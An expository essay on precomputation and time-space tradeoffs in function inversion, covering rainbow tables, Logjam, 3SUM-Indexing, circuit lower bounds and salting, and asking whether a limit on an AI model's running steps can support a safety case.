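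Passwords are a much easier target. Websites typically store a *hash* of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Kuszmaul and Kuszmaul (2026) note in *Dynamic and Optimal Function Inversion in the Small-Time Regime* that attackers have widely used a variation of Hellman's method, the *rainbow table*, to recover passwords from hashes. The difficulty depends on the number of possible inputs, N, rather than the length of the hash, so an attacker can keep N small by considering only short passwords. There are about 2.1 × 10¹¹ passwords of eight lowercase letters, for which Hellman's rule gives about 35 million stored chains and 35 million steps, both manageable on an ordinary computer.

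The hash function is usually public. Chung, Guo and colleagues (2020) point out in *Tight Quantum Time-Space Tradeoffs for Function Inversion* that nobody can then prevent an attacker from doing heavy precomputation on it. Websites can make the precomputed results less useful by *salting*, which means mixing a random string into each password before hashing it.

### Functions with very common outputs

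Hellman's method can fail badly for functions that are far from random. Suppose 1% of all inputs share a single output. A chain would reach that output after about a hundred steps on average, and nearly all the chains in a table would merge there.

The tradeoff depends on the *collision probability* q, the chance that two randomly chosen inputs have the same output. Amos Fiat and Moni Naor showed in 1991 that the general rule is S²T = N³q. For a random function, q is about 2/N, which gives Hellman's rule apart from a constant factor. In the example with the common output, q is at least 1/10,000, so for N = 10¹² even 10¹⁰ stored entries would save no time.

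Fiat and Naor solved this by storing a list of about S random inputs and their outputs in part of the advice. If many more than N/S inputs share an output, that output is almost certain to be on the list. The online phase first checks the list for the target. If the target isn't there, it uses chains, which both phases build to avoid the listed outputs. Each of the remaining outputs has at most about N/S inputs, so the collision probability is now at most about 1/S. Putting q = 1/S into the general rule gives S³T = N³ for every function. Fiat and Naor also proved that their method works, whereas Hellman had relied on a plausible assumption about how his variants of f behave.

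The table compares the three rules, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Function | Rule | S = T | S = T for N = 10¹² | T for N = 10¹² and S = 10¹¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | ST = N | N^(1/2) | 10⁶ | 10 |
| Random function (Hellman) | S²T = N² | N^(2/3) | 10⁸ | 100 |
| Any function (Fiat and Naor) | S³T = N³ | N^(3/4) | 10⁹ | 1,000 |

Multiplying the storage by ten divides the running time by 10 for a permutation, by 100 for a random function under Hellman's method, and by 1,000 under Fiat and Naor's rule. But the last two need a larger store before they save any time. For N = 10¹², Hellman's method needs more than 10⁶ entries to be faster than a search without advice, and Fiat and Naor's needs more than 10⁸.

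The preprocessing typically takes about N steps, as much work as one search without advice, according to *Data Structures Meet Cryptography* (Golovnev, Guo and colleagues, 2019). An attacker with only one target therefore saves time after y arrives but does no less work in total. An attacker with many targets can reuse the preprocessing for all of them.

### Smaller and larger stores

*Revisiting Time-Space Tradeoffs for Function Inversion*, by Golovnev, Guo and colleagues, improves on Fiat and Naor's rule when the store is small. The new rule is ST = N^1.5 when S is less than T. For N = 10¹², 10⁷ stored entries are enough to invert any function in 10¹¹ steps, a tenth of the time that a search without advice may need. Fiat and Naor's method would save no time with a store of this size.

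The improvement comes from having both phases compute the list of random inputs and outputs from the same random numbers instead of storing it, so the list can have about T entries rather than S. Dinur and Golovnev point out two disadvantages. The online phase needs working memory for about T entries, which is more than the advice takes up. If the two phases have no shared source of random numbers, the known way to make the method work needs unlimited preprocessing and a nonuniform online phase.

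For general functions, nobody knows whether a store with far fewer than √N entries (a million when N = 10¹²) can help at all.

Kuszmaul and Kuszmaul study the opposite case, where the store is only slightly smaller than a full table. They reduce its size by a factor of t and answer in about t steps, instead of the t³ steps given by Fiat and Naor's rule. This is optimal up to constant factors, but it works only for t up to about log N / log log N, or roughly 7 for N = 10¹². When one value of f changes, their method can also update the store in about t steps without repeating the whole precomputation.

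### An attack that no one can prepare

These rules treat f as a black box that can only be evaluated. Some functions have structure that an attacker can use. One example comes from P-256, an elliptic curve that the US agency NIST standardized for digital signatures and key agreement. The curve has about 2²⁵⁶ points and a rule for adding two points to get a third. For a fixed point P, kP means the sum of k copies of P. Computing kP is fast even when k is enormous, but finding k from kP, which is called the *discrete-logarithm problem*, appears to be very hard. A user keeps k secret and publishes Q = kP.

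The standard attack without stored results takes about 2¹²⁸ additions. It consists of many walks over the curve, in which each point determines the next. The attacker chooses a and b, starts a walk from aP + bQ, and keeps track of both multiples. The walk stops at a *distinguished point*, one whose first coordinate ends in a fixed number of zero bits. If two walks meet, they merge and stop at the same distinguished point. Merging limits Hellman's tables, but it helps here because it gives the attacker two different expressions for the same point, which can be solved for k.

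In Bernstein and Lange's attack, the attacker carries out most of the walks before knowing Q, so these walks start from multiples of P alone. The attacker stores about 2⁸⁵ distinguished points, the cube root of the number of points on the curve. Each stored point is the end of a walk of about 2⁸⁵ steps, so the precomputation takes about 2¹⁷⁰ additions. When a public key Q arrives, the attacker begins a new walk from aP + bQ. Each step has about one chance in 2⁸⁵ of landing on a point that an earlier walk visited. Bernstein and Lange conservatively estimate that a walk of about 2⁸⁶ steps succeeds at least 23% of the time. If it fails, the attacker can try again from another starting point.

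The online phase takes about 2⁴², or four trillion, times fewer steps than the standard attack, but the precomputation takes about four trillion times more. On a machine that did 10¹⁸ additions per second, a walk of 2⁸⁶ steps would take about two and a half years, and the precomputation would take about 5 × 10²⁵ years.

Bernstein and Lange see no practical threat and write, "Users have nothing to worry about." They criticize the usual definitions of security, which count the time an attack takes to run but not the work of finding it. Under such a definition, breaking P-256 takes far fewer than the 2¹²⁸ steps cryptographers claim. They propose changing the definitions to count this work. A safety argument that relies only on a limit on running steps has the same weakness.

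### Logjam

In 2015, researchers carried out a similar attack on *Diffie–Hellman key exchange* as websites were using it. This method lets two computers agree on a secret key while others listen. Both use the same public prime p and number g. One computer chooses a secret number a and sends the remainder when gᵃ is divided by p. The other chooses a secret number b and sends the remainder of gᵇ. Each can then compute the remainder of gᵃᵇ, which they use as their key. An eavesdropper who can find a from the remainder of gᵃ can also compute the key, so security depends on the difficulty of another discrete-logarithm problem.

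Here, the attacker can prepare by finding the exponents of small primes. Take p = 101 and g = 2. On division by 101, 2⁶⁹ leaves a remainder of 3, 2²⁴ leaves 5 and 2⁹ leaves 7. With these exponents stored, the attacker can find many others:

- If the target is 90, it factors as 2 × 3 × 3 × 5. The exponents add up to 1 + 69 + 69 + 24 = 163. Since 2¹⁰⁰ leaves a remainder of 1, the answer is 63.
- If the target is 53, which is a prime not in the store, the attacker can double it. This gives 106, which leaves a remainder of 5. Since 5 has exponent 24, 53 has exponent 23.

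The stored exponents work for every target but only for one prime p. Attacks on primes of realistic size use a much more sophisticated method, the number field sieve, but they also run a long stage once for each prime and a short stage for each target.

*Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, by Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, presents an attack called Logjam, in which an attacker between a browser and a web server makes them fall back to a weak form of Diffie–Hellman. This form uses 512-bit primes and is left over from regulations of the 1990s. According to the paper's slides, 97% of the servers that still allowed it used one of three primes that came with common software. One of these, included with the Apache web server since 2005, accounted for 80%.

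The precomputation for one such prime took about a week. Two stages ran for a total of 18 hours on 2,000 to 3,000 processor cores, and a third ran for 120 hours on 288 cores. After that, finding an individual key took a median of 70 seconds on 36 cores. The precomputation used about 70,000 to 90,000 core-hours, around 100,000 times the roughly 0.7 core-hours needed to find each key.

The attacker had to find the key while the browser was still waiting for a connection, so the browser's wait acted as a limit on running time. A week would have been far too long, but 70 seconds was close enough to the limit that the researchers could point to many ways to work around the delay. The May 2015 version of *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* estimates that the attack could compromise connections to 7% of the million most popular websites.

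### How precomputation refuted a conjecture

Precomputation also overturned a conjecture about the time needed to answer questions in *3SUM-Indexing*, a variant of the *3SUM problem*. The 3SUM problem asks whether a list of n whole numbers contains two that add up to a third. A simple method takes about n² steps, and many theorists conjecture that no method is substantially faster. In 3SUM-Indexing, the list is available in advance, and each question gives a number y and asks for a pair from the list that adds up to y.

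There are two obvious solutions. The first stores the list in order and takes about n steps. It begins with the smallest and largest numbers, replaces the smaller with the next one up if their sum is too low, and replaces the larger with the next one down if it is too high. The second solution stores the sums of all n² pairs and looks up y. Golovnev and colleagues (2019) list three conjectures that theorists had made about anything in between, from the weakest to the strongest:

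- Answering almost immediately requires about n² stored entries.
- S × T must be at least about n².
- Any method substantially faster than n steps requires about n² stored entries.

They refuted the last conjecture. Let f(i, j) be the sum of the ith and jth numbers in the list. Finding a pair that adds up to y means inverting f, which has n² possible inputs. Because the sums could be very large, they first hash them into a range of about n². Fiat and Naor's rule with N = n² then gives S³T = n⁶. For example, S can be n^1.9 and T can be n^0.3. For a list of a million numbers, this means about 2.5 × 10¹¹ entries instead of 10¹², and about 63 steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The conjecture implied that any substantial saving in storage would raise the time to about a million steps. Kopelowitz and Porat found a similar method independently.

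The method that refuted the conjecture in 2019 used a tool that cryptographers had published 28 years earlier. Before that, the conjecture looked reasonable because only the two obvious solutions were known.

The two weaker conjectures still stand, and Golovnev and colleagues use the second to design functions that resist precomputation. From a public random function F with about N inputs, they construct a function G that takes two inputs, applies F to each twice to get longer outputs, and adds the results. Inverting G then means solving 3SUM-Indexing. Hellman's method inverts F with S and T both equal to N^(2/3), but an attack on G would need ST to be about N² if an unproved version of the second conjecture, for typical lists, is true. For N = 10¹², that would raise the product of storage and time from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁴.

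Function inversion is still the main technique for 3SUM-Indexing, as *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space* (2026) notes. The 2019 rule, the best known until December 2025, is faster than scanning the sorted list only when S exceeds n^(5/3). Dinur and Golovnev then found a better rule, ST = n^2.5, for S between n^1.5 and n^1.75. For a million numbers and 10¹⁰ stored entries, it reduces the time from 10⁶ steps to 10⁵.

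The algorithm uses a property of addition that a black-box method would not use. It chooses two random primes p and q, both around n, and groups the pairs by the remainder of their sum on division by q. Given a group and the first number of a pair, a binary search finds a second number that fits. Each group therefore defines a function with only n inputs, whose output is the remainder of the sum on division by p. To answer a question, the online phase inverts only one of these functions. Each function gets about S/n of the store, which is small enough for the improved rule for small stores to help. That rule gives (S/n) × T = n^1.5, or ST = n^2.5.

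*Function Inversion Reporting* (Dinur, Golovnev and colleagues, 2026) further reduces the running time for the version of the problem that asks for every pair with the given sum. If there are k such pairs, the time falls from k × n⁶/S³ to n⁶/S³ + k × n⁴/S². With a million numbers, 10¹¹ stored entries and 1,000 pairs to find, that is about 10⁵ steps instead of 10⁶.

None of these methods contradicts the original 3SUM conjecture, because the preprocessing takes about n² steps. One way to solve 3SUM is to preprocess the list and then ask about each of its n numbers. With the December 2025 method and n^(5/3) stored entries, each answer takes about n^(5/6) steps, so all n answers take about n^(11/6) steps, less than n². If the conjecture is true, the preprocessing must therefore take about n² steps.

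## What a limit on running steps still rules out

Faster ways of inverting functions show what stored results can achieve. A safety argument needs proof of the opposite, that stored results cannot reduce the running time any further. To survive any future training run, a guarantee must have this form:

*For every advice string of S bits, every procedure that takes at most T steps fails on nearly all questions.*

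The guarantee holds for every advice string, including those containing results that nobody has computed yet, so extra training compute cannot overturn it. The limit S is necessary because an unlimited store could hold all the answers. Even a small store can hold a few, which is why the guarantee is limited to "nearly all". S must include everything the system had before the question arrived: its weights, its program, and any files or memory it can consult. Developers can measure S by adding up file sizes.

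The simplest such guarantee concerns how much of the input a procedure can read. Suppose the task is to say whether a list of 1,000 new coin flips contains an even number of heads. A procedure that reads only 999 of the flips will be right half the time, whatever it has stored, because the unread flip decides the answer.

A problem that is hard for ordinary programs can be easier for a program that has stored the right data in advance. *Hardness Self-Amplification in Linear Algebra and Fine-Grained Cryptography* (2026) uses a fixed public n-by-n matrix M to build a function that turns a list x of n numbers into the list Mx. The paper's claim that this function is hard to invert covers only uniform algorithms. It cannot cover more, because anyone who has stored the inverse of M can recover x with one multiplication, in about n² steps. The usual school method for solving the n equations takes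 about n³ steps. For n = 10,000, the stored matrix reduces the work from about 10¹² steps to 10⁸.

### Most functions need a huge store

In 1949, Claude Shannon showed by counting that most functions need large circuits. A yes-or-no function of n bits gives one of two answers for each of 2ⁿ inputs, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) such functions. As estimated earlier, a circuit with s gates takes about 2s log₂ s bits to describe, so there are far fewer such circuits than functions when s is well below 2ⁿ/n.

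There are 2^(1.07 billion) Boolean functions of n = 30 bits. There are fewer than 2^(0.94 billion) circuits with up to 17.8 million gates, even if each gate can compute any function of two bits. These circuits therefore compute fewer than one in 2^(100 million) of the functions. *Circuit Depth Reductions* (2018) states the general result that a random function of n bits needs on the order of 2ⁿ/n gates with probability approaching 1 as n grows.

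We can also apply the count directly to advice. A fixed program computes at most one function for each advice string, so S bits of advice give it at most 2^S functions. The example model with 100 billion weights stores 1.6 × 10¹² bits, but there are 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) yes-or-no functions of 41 bits. Training can therefore make the model compute only a negligible fraction of them. This limit comes from the size of the store, so it holds even with unlimited running time.

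Shannon's argument has the right form, but it doesn't identify a specific hard function. A typical random function has no pattern, and people rarely need answers to questions without one. Chen, Hirahara and Ren (2024) come closer to a specific problem in *Symmetric Exponential Time Requires Near-Maximum Circuit Size*. They prove that circuits of nearly the maximum size are necessary for some problem in a class where a judge hears evidence from two opposing sides and then has exponential time to decide. This class includes problems far harder than anyone can solve in practice.

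### Yao's bound for function inversion

Yao's 1990 theorem gives a guarantee for one specific task, function inversion. It applies to random functions as well as permutations, and it states that inverting a function on N points with S bits of advice and T evaluations requires S × T to be at least about N. The proof can be understood as a compression argument. Suppose that f is a random permutation of the numbers from 1 to N, and that some procedure can invert f with S bits of advice and T evaluations.

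1. A sender wants to transmit the whole table of f. There are N! possible tables, so the average message must have about log₂(N!) bits, whatever code the sender uses.
2. The sender transmits the advice, which takes S bits, and leaves some entries out of the table. To restore a missing entry, the receiver runs the inversion procedure on its output y and obtains the input x.
3. During this run, the procedure evaluates f at up to T places, and the receiver needs those entries first. The sender can therefore leave out only about one entry in every T, or N/T in total.
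4. Ignoring logarithmic factors, each omission saves about one bit. If N/T were much larger than S, the message would be shorter than the minimum in step 1. So S is at least about N/T.

The sender can spend any amount of time preparing the advice, so the bound holds for every amount of training compute.

A procedure that works only occasionally could still be dangerous. Coretti, Guo and Dodis show in *Non-Uniform Bounds in the Random-Permutation, Ideal-Cipher, and Generic-Group Models* that the chance of inverting a random permutation is at most about (T + ST)/N. With a store of S = 1.6 × 10¹² bits, a limit of T = 10¹⁵ evaluations and N = 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, that chance is at most about five in a trillion. Limits on running steps and storage together therefore give a guarantee here, provided that the system can only evaluate the permutation and cannot exploit its internal structure.

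Hellman's method matches Yao's bound for permutations but leaves a large gap for random functions. With N = 10¹² and 10⁸ stored entries, Hellman's method takes about 10⁸ steps, while Yao's bound excludes only methods that take fewer than about 10⁴. A limit of a million steps would rule out Hellman's method, but nobody can prove that it would rule out every method.

In *Lower Bounds on the Time/Memory Tradeoff of Function Inversion*, Chawin, Haitner and Mazor (2021) list many later papers that extend Yao's result without improving it. They prove a much stronger bound for *linear advice*, where the advice for the sum of two functions is the sum of their advice strings. In that case, S + T log N must be at least proportional to N, so stored results save very little.

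The proof uses a communication puzzle. Alice and Bob each have a set of numbers and want to know whether the sets overlap. Alice picks a function that is 0 on her set and random elsewhere, and Bob does the same with his. The sum of the two functions is 0 on any shared number and random elsewhere. Alice sends Bob her S bits of advice, which he adds to his own to get advice for the sum. He then uses the inversion procedure to look for an input that gives 0, asking Alice for one value at each evaluation. They exchange about S + T log N bits, and an earlier theorem shows that this puzzle requires a number of bits proportional to N.

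Nobody has improved Yao's bound in general. *Non-Adaptive Cryptanalytic Time-Space Lower Bounds via a Shearer-like Inequality for Permutations* (Dinur, Keller and Marmor, 2025) describes an explanation that Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan gave in 2019. It concerns procedures that choose all their evaluations from y alone, before looking at the advice or any value of f. These procedures seem very weak, and the only known ones either store nearly the whole table or evaluate f nearly everywhere. But a much better lower bound even for them would settle a question that Leslie Valiant asked in 1977. He wanted an explicit function that no circuit of size proportional to n and depth proportional to log n can compute.

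The connection comes from Valiant, who rearranged such a circuit to show that a small set of middle gates can carry most of the information, so that each output depends only on those gates and a few of the inputs. If the inputs are the table of f and the outputs are its inverses, the middle gates act as the advice, and the few inputs that each output reads act as the evaluations. A proof that no such inversion procedure exists would therefore prove that no such circuit exists. Kuszmaul and Kuszmaul mention a related result that, for procedures without this restriction, any improvement on Yao's bound would give new lower bounds for depth-two circuits whose gates can compute any function.

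Dinur et al. prove sharp bounds for discrete logarithms, the problem behind the attack on P-256, against attackers who can only combine group elements and who fix the pattern of combinations in advance. With S bits of advice and T combinations in a group of N elements, such an attacker succeeds with probability at most about 3T²/N + 2.8ST/N. To succeed reliably with far fewer than √N steps, the attacker needs far more than √N bits of advice. If each step can depend on the one before, S and T can both be about N^(1/3). For P-256, √N is about 2¹²⁸ and N^(1/3) is about 2⁸⁵. Stored results therefore help much less with this problem when a system has to work in parallel, which is a reason to limit the number of consecutive steps as well as the total.

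### Why theorists doubt that advice makes satisfiability easy

No comparable bound is known for satisfiability. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1980 that if satisfiability is in P/poly, the *polynomial hierarchy* collapses to its second level. Their theorem is the main evidence that polynomial advice does not make satisfiability easy.

The polynomial hierarchy sorts problems by how many times "there is" and "for every" alternate in the question. Satisfiability, the question of whether there is an assignment that makes a formula true, is on the first level. A second-level question might be whether there is a move for White that leaves White ahead for every reply by Black. The third level adds another "there is", and so on. Most theorists believe that each level contains problems that the levels below do not. If the hierarchy collapsed to the second level, two alternations would be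 enough to express a question with any fixed number of them.

The proof starts from a question of the form "For every x, is there a y that passes some quick test with x?" Suppose that small circuits can decide whether a formula is satisfiable. We can then use them to find a satisfying assignment. We set the first variable to true, check whether the remaining formula is satisfiable, change the variable to false if it isn't, and continue with the next variable. Some polynomial-size circuit C therefore finds a suitable y from x whenever there is one.

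The original question now has the same answer as "Is there a circuit C such that, for every x, C's output passes the test with x?" A faulty circuit can't cause a wrong "yes", because its output still has to pass the test for every x. This change puts "there is" before "for every" instead of after it. A third-level question has another "there is" at the front, so the same change leaves two in a row. These merge into one, which makes it a second-level question. Repeating the step reduces the higher levels in the same way.

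This is evidence rather than proof, since nobody has shown that the hierarchy doesn't collapse. If polynomial-time programs could solve satisfiability, the hierarchy would collapse to polynomial time, and nobody has ruled that out either. The theorem is also about how resource requirements grow with input length, so it doesn't rule out the chip that Arora and Barak imagine, which solves every instance up to a certain length.

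Conjectures about satisfiability can turn out to be false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis holds that satisfiability for formulas with three literals per clause takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables. A *literal* is a variable or its negation, and a *clause* joins literals with OR. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI has refuted this hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent is proportional to n/√(log n). The saving grows slowly, since √(log₂ n) is about 4.5 for a million variables. The algorithm is still far from polynomial and does not affect the argument about the hierarchy, but a safety case that relied on the hypothesis would now need revising.

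### When part of the question is known in advance

Part of a question is often available to a trained system long before anyone asks it. For example, the rules of a game or the laws of chemistry stay the same while the position or molecule changes. From the mid-1990s, Marco Cadoli, Francesco Donini, Paolo Liberatore and Marco Schaerf studied which problems become easy if the fixed part is processed first. Their model puts no limit on preprocessing time, but the result must have polynomial size. They found that many problems in logical reasoning stay hard even with this preprocessing, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

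One such argument goes back to Henry Kautz and Bart Selman in 1992. Each possible clause with three literals over n variables gets a switch and the rule "if this switch is on, the clause must hold". For n = 100, there are 1,293,600 such rules. The rules are fixed, and each question is whether a given set of switches can all be on at once. We can express any formula made of these clauses by choosing its switches, and the answer is "yes" exactly when that formula is satisfiable. Since the same rules work for every such formula with n variables, a polynomial-size store that made these questions easy would be advice for satisfiability, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

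Planning can encode the same problem. The starting situation lists the clauses of a formula. The available actions are to set each variable once, to true or false, and to tick off a clause that contains a true literal or isn't on the list. The goal is to tick off every possible clause, so a plan exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Because the actions are always the same, no polynomial amount of preparation makes planning with them easy in every case unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

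These results concern whether a store can handle every case. They show that some starting situations probably stay hard, but not how often people meet those situations. A store that handles only familiar situations would be consistent with these results.

### Salting and fresh instances

Salting makes typical questions hard to answer from stored results, because an attacker who built a table without knowing the salt built it for the wrong function.

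Coretti and colleagues provide a tool for calculating how long the salt must be. For tasks such as inversion, they show that S bits of advice about a random permutation are worth at most about as much as the power to fix ST of its values in advance. Without a salt, the chance that the secret input is among the fixed ones is ST/N. Now suppose the salt selects one of K independent random permutations. The same ST fixed values are spread over K × N places, so the chance that one of them is the right input under the right salt falls to ST/(KN). Adding the chance of finding the input by trying T values gives the bound, up to a small constant factor:

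chance of success ≤ T/N + ST/(KN)

When K is at least S, the second term is no larger than the first, so the advice can at most double the bound. A 41-bit salt is enough for a store of 1.6 × 10¹² bits. With a 128-bit salt, which is a common length, the advice term is about 2 × 10²⁶ times smaller than the direct-search term.

A *fresh instance* is a question with enough new randomness that no feasible store of results could already contain its answer. A salt makes a question fresh but doesn't make it hard. An attacker who makes a billion guesses has about a 1 in 200 chance of finding a random password of eight lowercase letters, whether or not the website uses a salt.

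The new randomness also has to change whatever the stored results depend on. In the Logjam attack, the secret numbers were new for every connection, but the preparation depended only on the prime, which stayed the same. A new prime for each connection would have made the preparation useless.

Finally, the bound assumes that the functions are random, but real ciphers and hash functions are designed, and a flaw in the design can serve as a short piece of advice that works with every salt. Salting stops attackers from reusing a table of results, but not from exploiting such a flaw. Willison (2026) wrote that Anthropic had found cryptographic weaknesses using its model Claude Mythos Preview, at a cost of $100,000 in tokens.

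### How little is proved about specific problems

Proving that a real cipher has no shortcut would require a strong lower bound for an *explicit* function, one that we can specify and compute. Theorists know very few such bounds. Their main method for general circuits is *gate elimination*. They set the inputs to 0 or 1 one at a time, and after each step they remove the gates that are no longer needed. If they can always remove at least c gates per input, a circuit with n inputs must have had at least about cn gates.

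The parity function outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. In a parity circuit built from AND, OR and NOT gates, setting one input to a suitable value removes at least three gates. Claus Schnorr used this to prove that parity of n inputs needs at least 3(n − 1) gates. *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026) revisits his proof. If gates can compute any function of two bits, parity needs only n − 1.

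In this more generous model, Norbert Blum proved a bound of about 3n gates for another function in the 1980s. More than thirty years later, Find, Golovnev and colleagues raised it to (3 + 1/86)n in *A better-than-3n lower bound for the circuit complexity of an explicit function*. Li and Yang then reached 3.1n, which was still the record in April 2026. That month, *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (2026) noted that nobody could name a function in NP that needs even 10n gates. (NP contains the problems whose solutions a polynomial-time program can check.) Chukhin and colleagues give the current record as 3.5n, by Mishra and Santhanam, but Yianni and Allahyar (2026), in *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT*, credit the same two researchers with about 4n.

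Yianni and Allahyar study satisfiability for formulas with three literals per clause, written in binary. They raise the lower bound from n − 1 gates to about (17/7)n, or 2.43 gates per bit for very long formulas, and check the proof with the software Lean. Most theorists expect the true number of gates needed to grow faster than any polynomial.

These bounds are useless for setting a running limit. For a question of n = 1,000,000 bits, a bound of 4n is four million gates. A 5,000-token answer from a model with 100 billion weights corresponds to about 10¹⁸ gates. For a bound of 4n to rule out a circuit of that size, the question would have to be about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ bits long.

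Known methods for proving lower bounds have limits. *Circuit Depth Reductions* reports that one formal version of gate elimination cannot prove a bound above 5n. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found a broader obstacle in the 1990s, the *natural proofs barrier*. Many lower-bound proofs identify a property that most functions have but no function with small circuits has, and that is easy to check from a function's table. Such a property would also distinguish truly random functions from the imitations that cryptographers build with small circuits. So if strong cryptography exists, no proof of this kind can show that a problem lies outside P/poly. *Improved Circuit Lower Bounds and Quantum-Classical Separations* (2024) notes that the barrier already affects fixed-depth circuits with majority gates, a far weaker model than general circuits.

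Theorists have proved much stronger lower bounds for restricted circuits. One example is a depth-two circuit for parity, where AND gates read the inputs and their negations and a single OR gate combines the results. If an AND gate can output 1 but ignores one of the inputs, flipping that input while the gate outputs 1 changes the parity but not the gate's output, so the circuit is wrong in one of the two cases. Each useful AND gate must therefore read every input, which means it outputs 1 for only one input string. Half of all n-bit strings have odd parity, so the circuit needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ AND gates. For n = 100, that is about 6 × 10²⁹ gates, whereas an unrestricted circuit needs only 99.

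In the 1980s, Johan Håstad extended this to every fixed depth d. Parity requires circuits of size exponential in n^(1/(d−1)), even if each AND or OR gate can have any number of inputs, and circuits of about that size can compute it. The bound weakens quickly as the depth increases. For n = 10,000, n^(1/(d−1)) is 100 at depth three and 10 at depth five.

OpenAI found an explicit function with a slightly stronger bound at depth three, and *What the Machine Invented* (2026) lists the result with a formal proof in Lean. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (Li and Zhong, 2026) has since raised the exponent to the order of (n log n)^(1/(d−1)) for three functions. All three are computable in polynomial time, so they are hard only for very shallow circuits. These bounds apply to every circuit of the given depth, however much computation went into finding it.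 They do not apply to a system that can run for more consecutive steps than that depth allows.

### Which tasks are fresh

Guessing a new random key is the clearest example of a fresh instance. If a key has 128 random bits and a system can try 10¹⁵ keys, its chance of success is about 3 in 10²⁴. If the system has seen nothing that depends on the key, no training can improve these odds, whatever the cipher. Once it sees a message encrypted with the key, this limit also depends on the cipher having no shortcut for finding the key.

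A limit on running steps also restricts how much new material a system can read. With 10¹⁵ FLOP, a model with 100 billion weights can process only about 5,000 tokens. If someone hid a flaw at a random place in a new ten-million-token program, with nothing elsewhere to indicate where it is, the model would read the right place about once in 2,000 attempts.

Most intellectual work has much more recurring structure than a fresh cryptographic instance. A new proof can consist of standard steps, and a plan for an unfamiliar company can follow a familiar pattern. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about the *unit distance problem*, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*,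 the mathematical tools were not new, although this use of them appeared to be. The tools were available to learn beforehand, so the problem was not fresh in the cryptographic sense, even though it had been open for nearly 80 years.

A problem's reputation for difficulty is also weak evidence that solving it requires many steps. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expects language models to keep finding easy solutions to supposedly hard problems. However, the model produced the proof he was discussing after a prompt told it to divide its work among as many as 64 agents. Such results show that known methods can solve new problems, but not that a system could do so under a tight limit on running steps.

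The tasks that worry people usually combine parts that are new each time with parts that recur. An intruder who can get into a computer only by guessing a random key will fail. But intruders usually look for another way in, such as a common programming error or a reused password, and an AI system can learn about these in training. Fraud, manipulation and dangerous laboratory work also rely heavily on methods that people have used and described before. The system must still read or discover some new facts after the question arrives, but no known theorem sets a useful minimum number of steps for the recurring parts.

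Defenders can sometimes make earlier computation less useful by using longer random keys, new primes or separate salts. These measures strengthen the guarantee from a limit on running steps, but only for the parts of a task that the defender controls, which do not include human psychology or the laws of chemistry.

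## One computation spread over many questions

A table of password hashes saves work overall only if the attacker has many targets. The *amortized cost* of an answer is the total cost, including preparation, divided by the number of questions answered. If preparation costs P, each answer then costs T, and there are Q questions, the amortized cost is

P/Q + T

Let D be the cost of answering one question from scratch. Preparation pays off once P + QT is less than QD, so the break-even number of questions is

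Q = P/(D − T)

For example, if preparation takes P = 10⁹ steps, answering from scratch takes D = 10⁶, and answering after preparation takes T = 10³, then preparation breaks even at about 1,001 questions. For a single question, preparing takes about a thousand times as many steps as answering from scratch. For a million questions, the average per question, including preparation, is 2,000 steps, which is 500 times fewer than from scratch. More questions would lower this average further, but never below T.

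Now suppose a running limit allows 10,000 steps per question. That is too few to answer from scratch, but the prepared system can answer every question, including the first, when the preparation has still used more computation than it has saved. The number of questions affects whether the preparation is worthwhile, but not what the system can do with any one question, because the whole store is available each time. A safety assessment therefore needs separate figures for P and T, as their combined average can be misleading.

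### Training as preparation

For a language model, P is the training compute. Let w be the number of weights, x the number of training tokens and y the number of tokens the model generates over its lifetime. Training takes 6wx FLOP and inference takes 2wy FLOP by the rules of thumb given earlier, which *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) also uses.

The model in the earlier example had 10¹¹ weights and was trained on 10¹³ tokens, which took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It uses 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to produce a 1,000-token answer, so training took as much computation as 3 × 10¹⁰ such answers.

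Total inference compute equals training compute when 2wy = 6wx, or y = 3x. The number of weights cancels out, so the two are always equal when the model has generated three times as many tokens as it was trained on. Here, that is 3 × 10¹³ tokens, or 30 billion answers.

This is a realistic number for a popular service. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, cite OpenAI's March 2026 statement that its API was processing more than 15 billion tokens per minute. At that rate, 3 × 10¹³ tokens take about a day and a half. A single model would take longer to reach the crossover, because the traffic is spread over several models and probably includes customers' input as well as the models' output. But a widely used model can probably still reach it well within its lifetime.

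### Why developers overtrain small models

Developers pay for inference every time a model answers a question, so they have a reason to spend more on training if it makes each answer cheaper. They usually do this by training a smaller model for longer.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) deals with a simpler problem, which is how to get the best model from a fixed amount of training compute. Its answer became a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per weight. Chinchilla, the model built to test it, has 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Its *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, roughly follows the formula

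loss = E + A/w^α + B/x^β

where E, A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from many training runs. The second term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. A developer can therefore remove some weights and make up for the loss with more training tokens, within limits.

The Chinchilla rule does not count the computation used to run the model after training. Sardana and colleagues instead fix the loss and choose w and x to minimize the total computation, 6wx + 2wy, where w is the number of weights, x is the number of training tokens and y is the number of tokens processed in use. In one of their examples, a developer wants the quality of a Chinchilla-style model with 13 billion weights and expects the model to process 2 trillion tokens in use. Training a model with 7 billion weights on more data gives the same quality and saves 1.7 ×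 10²² FLOP, or 17% of the total.

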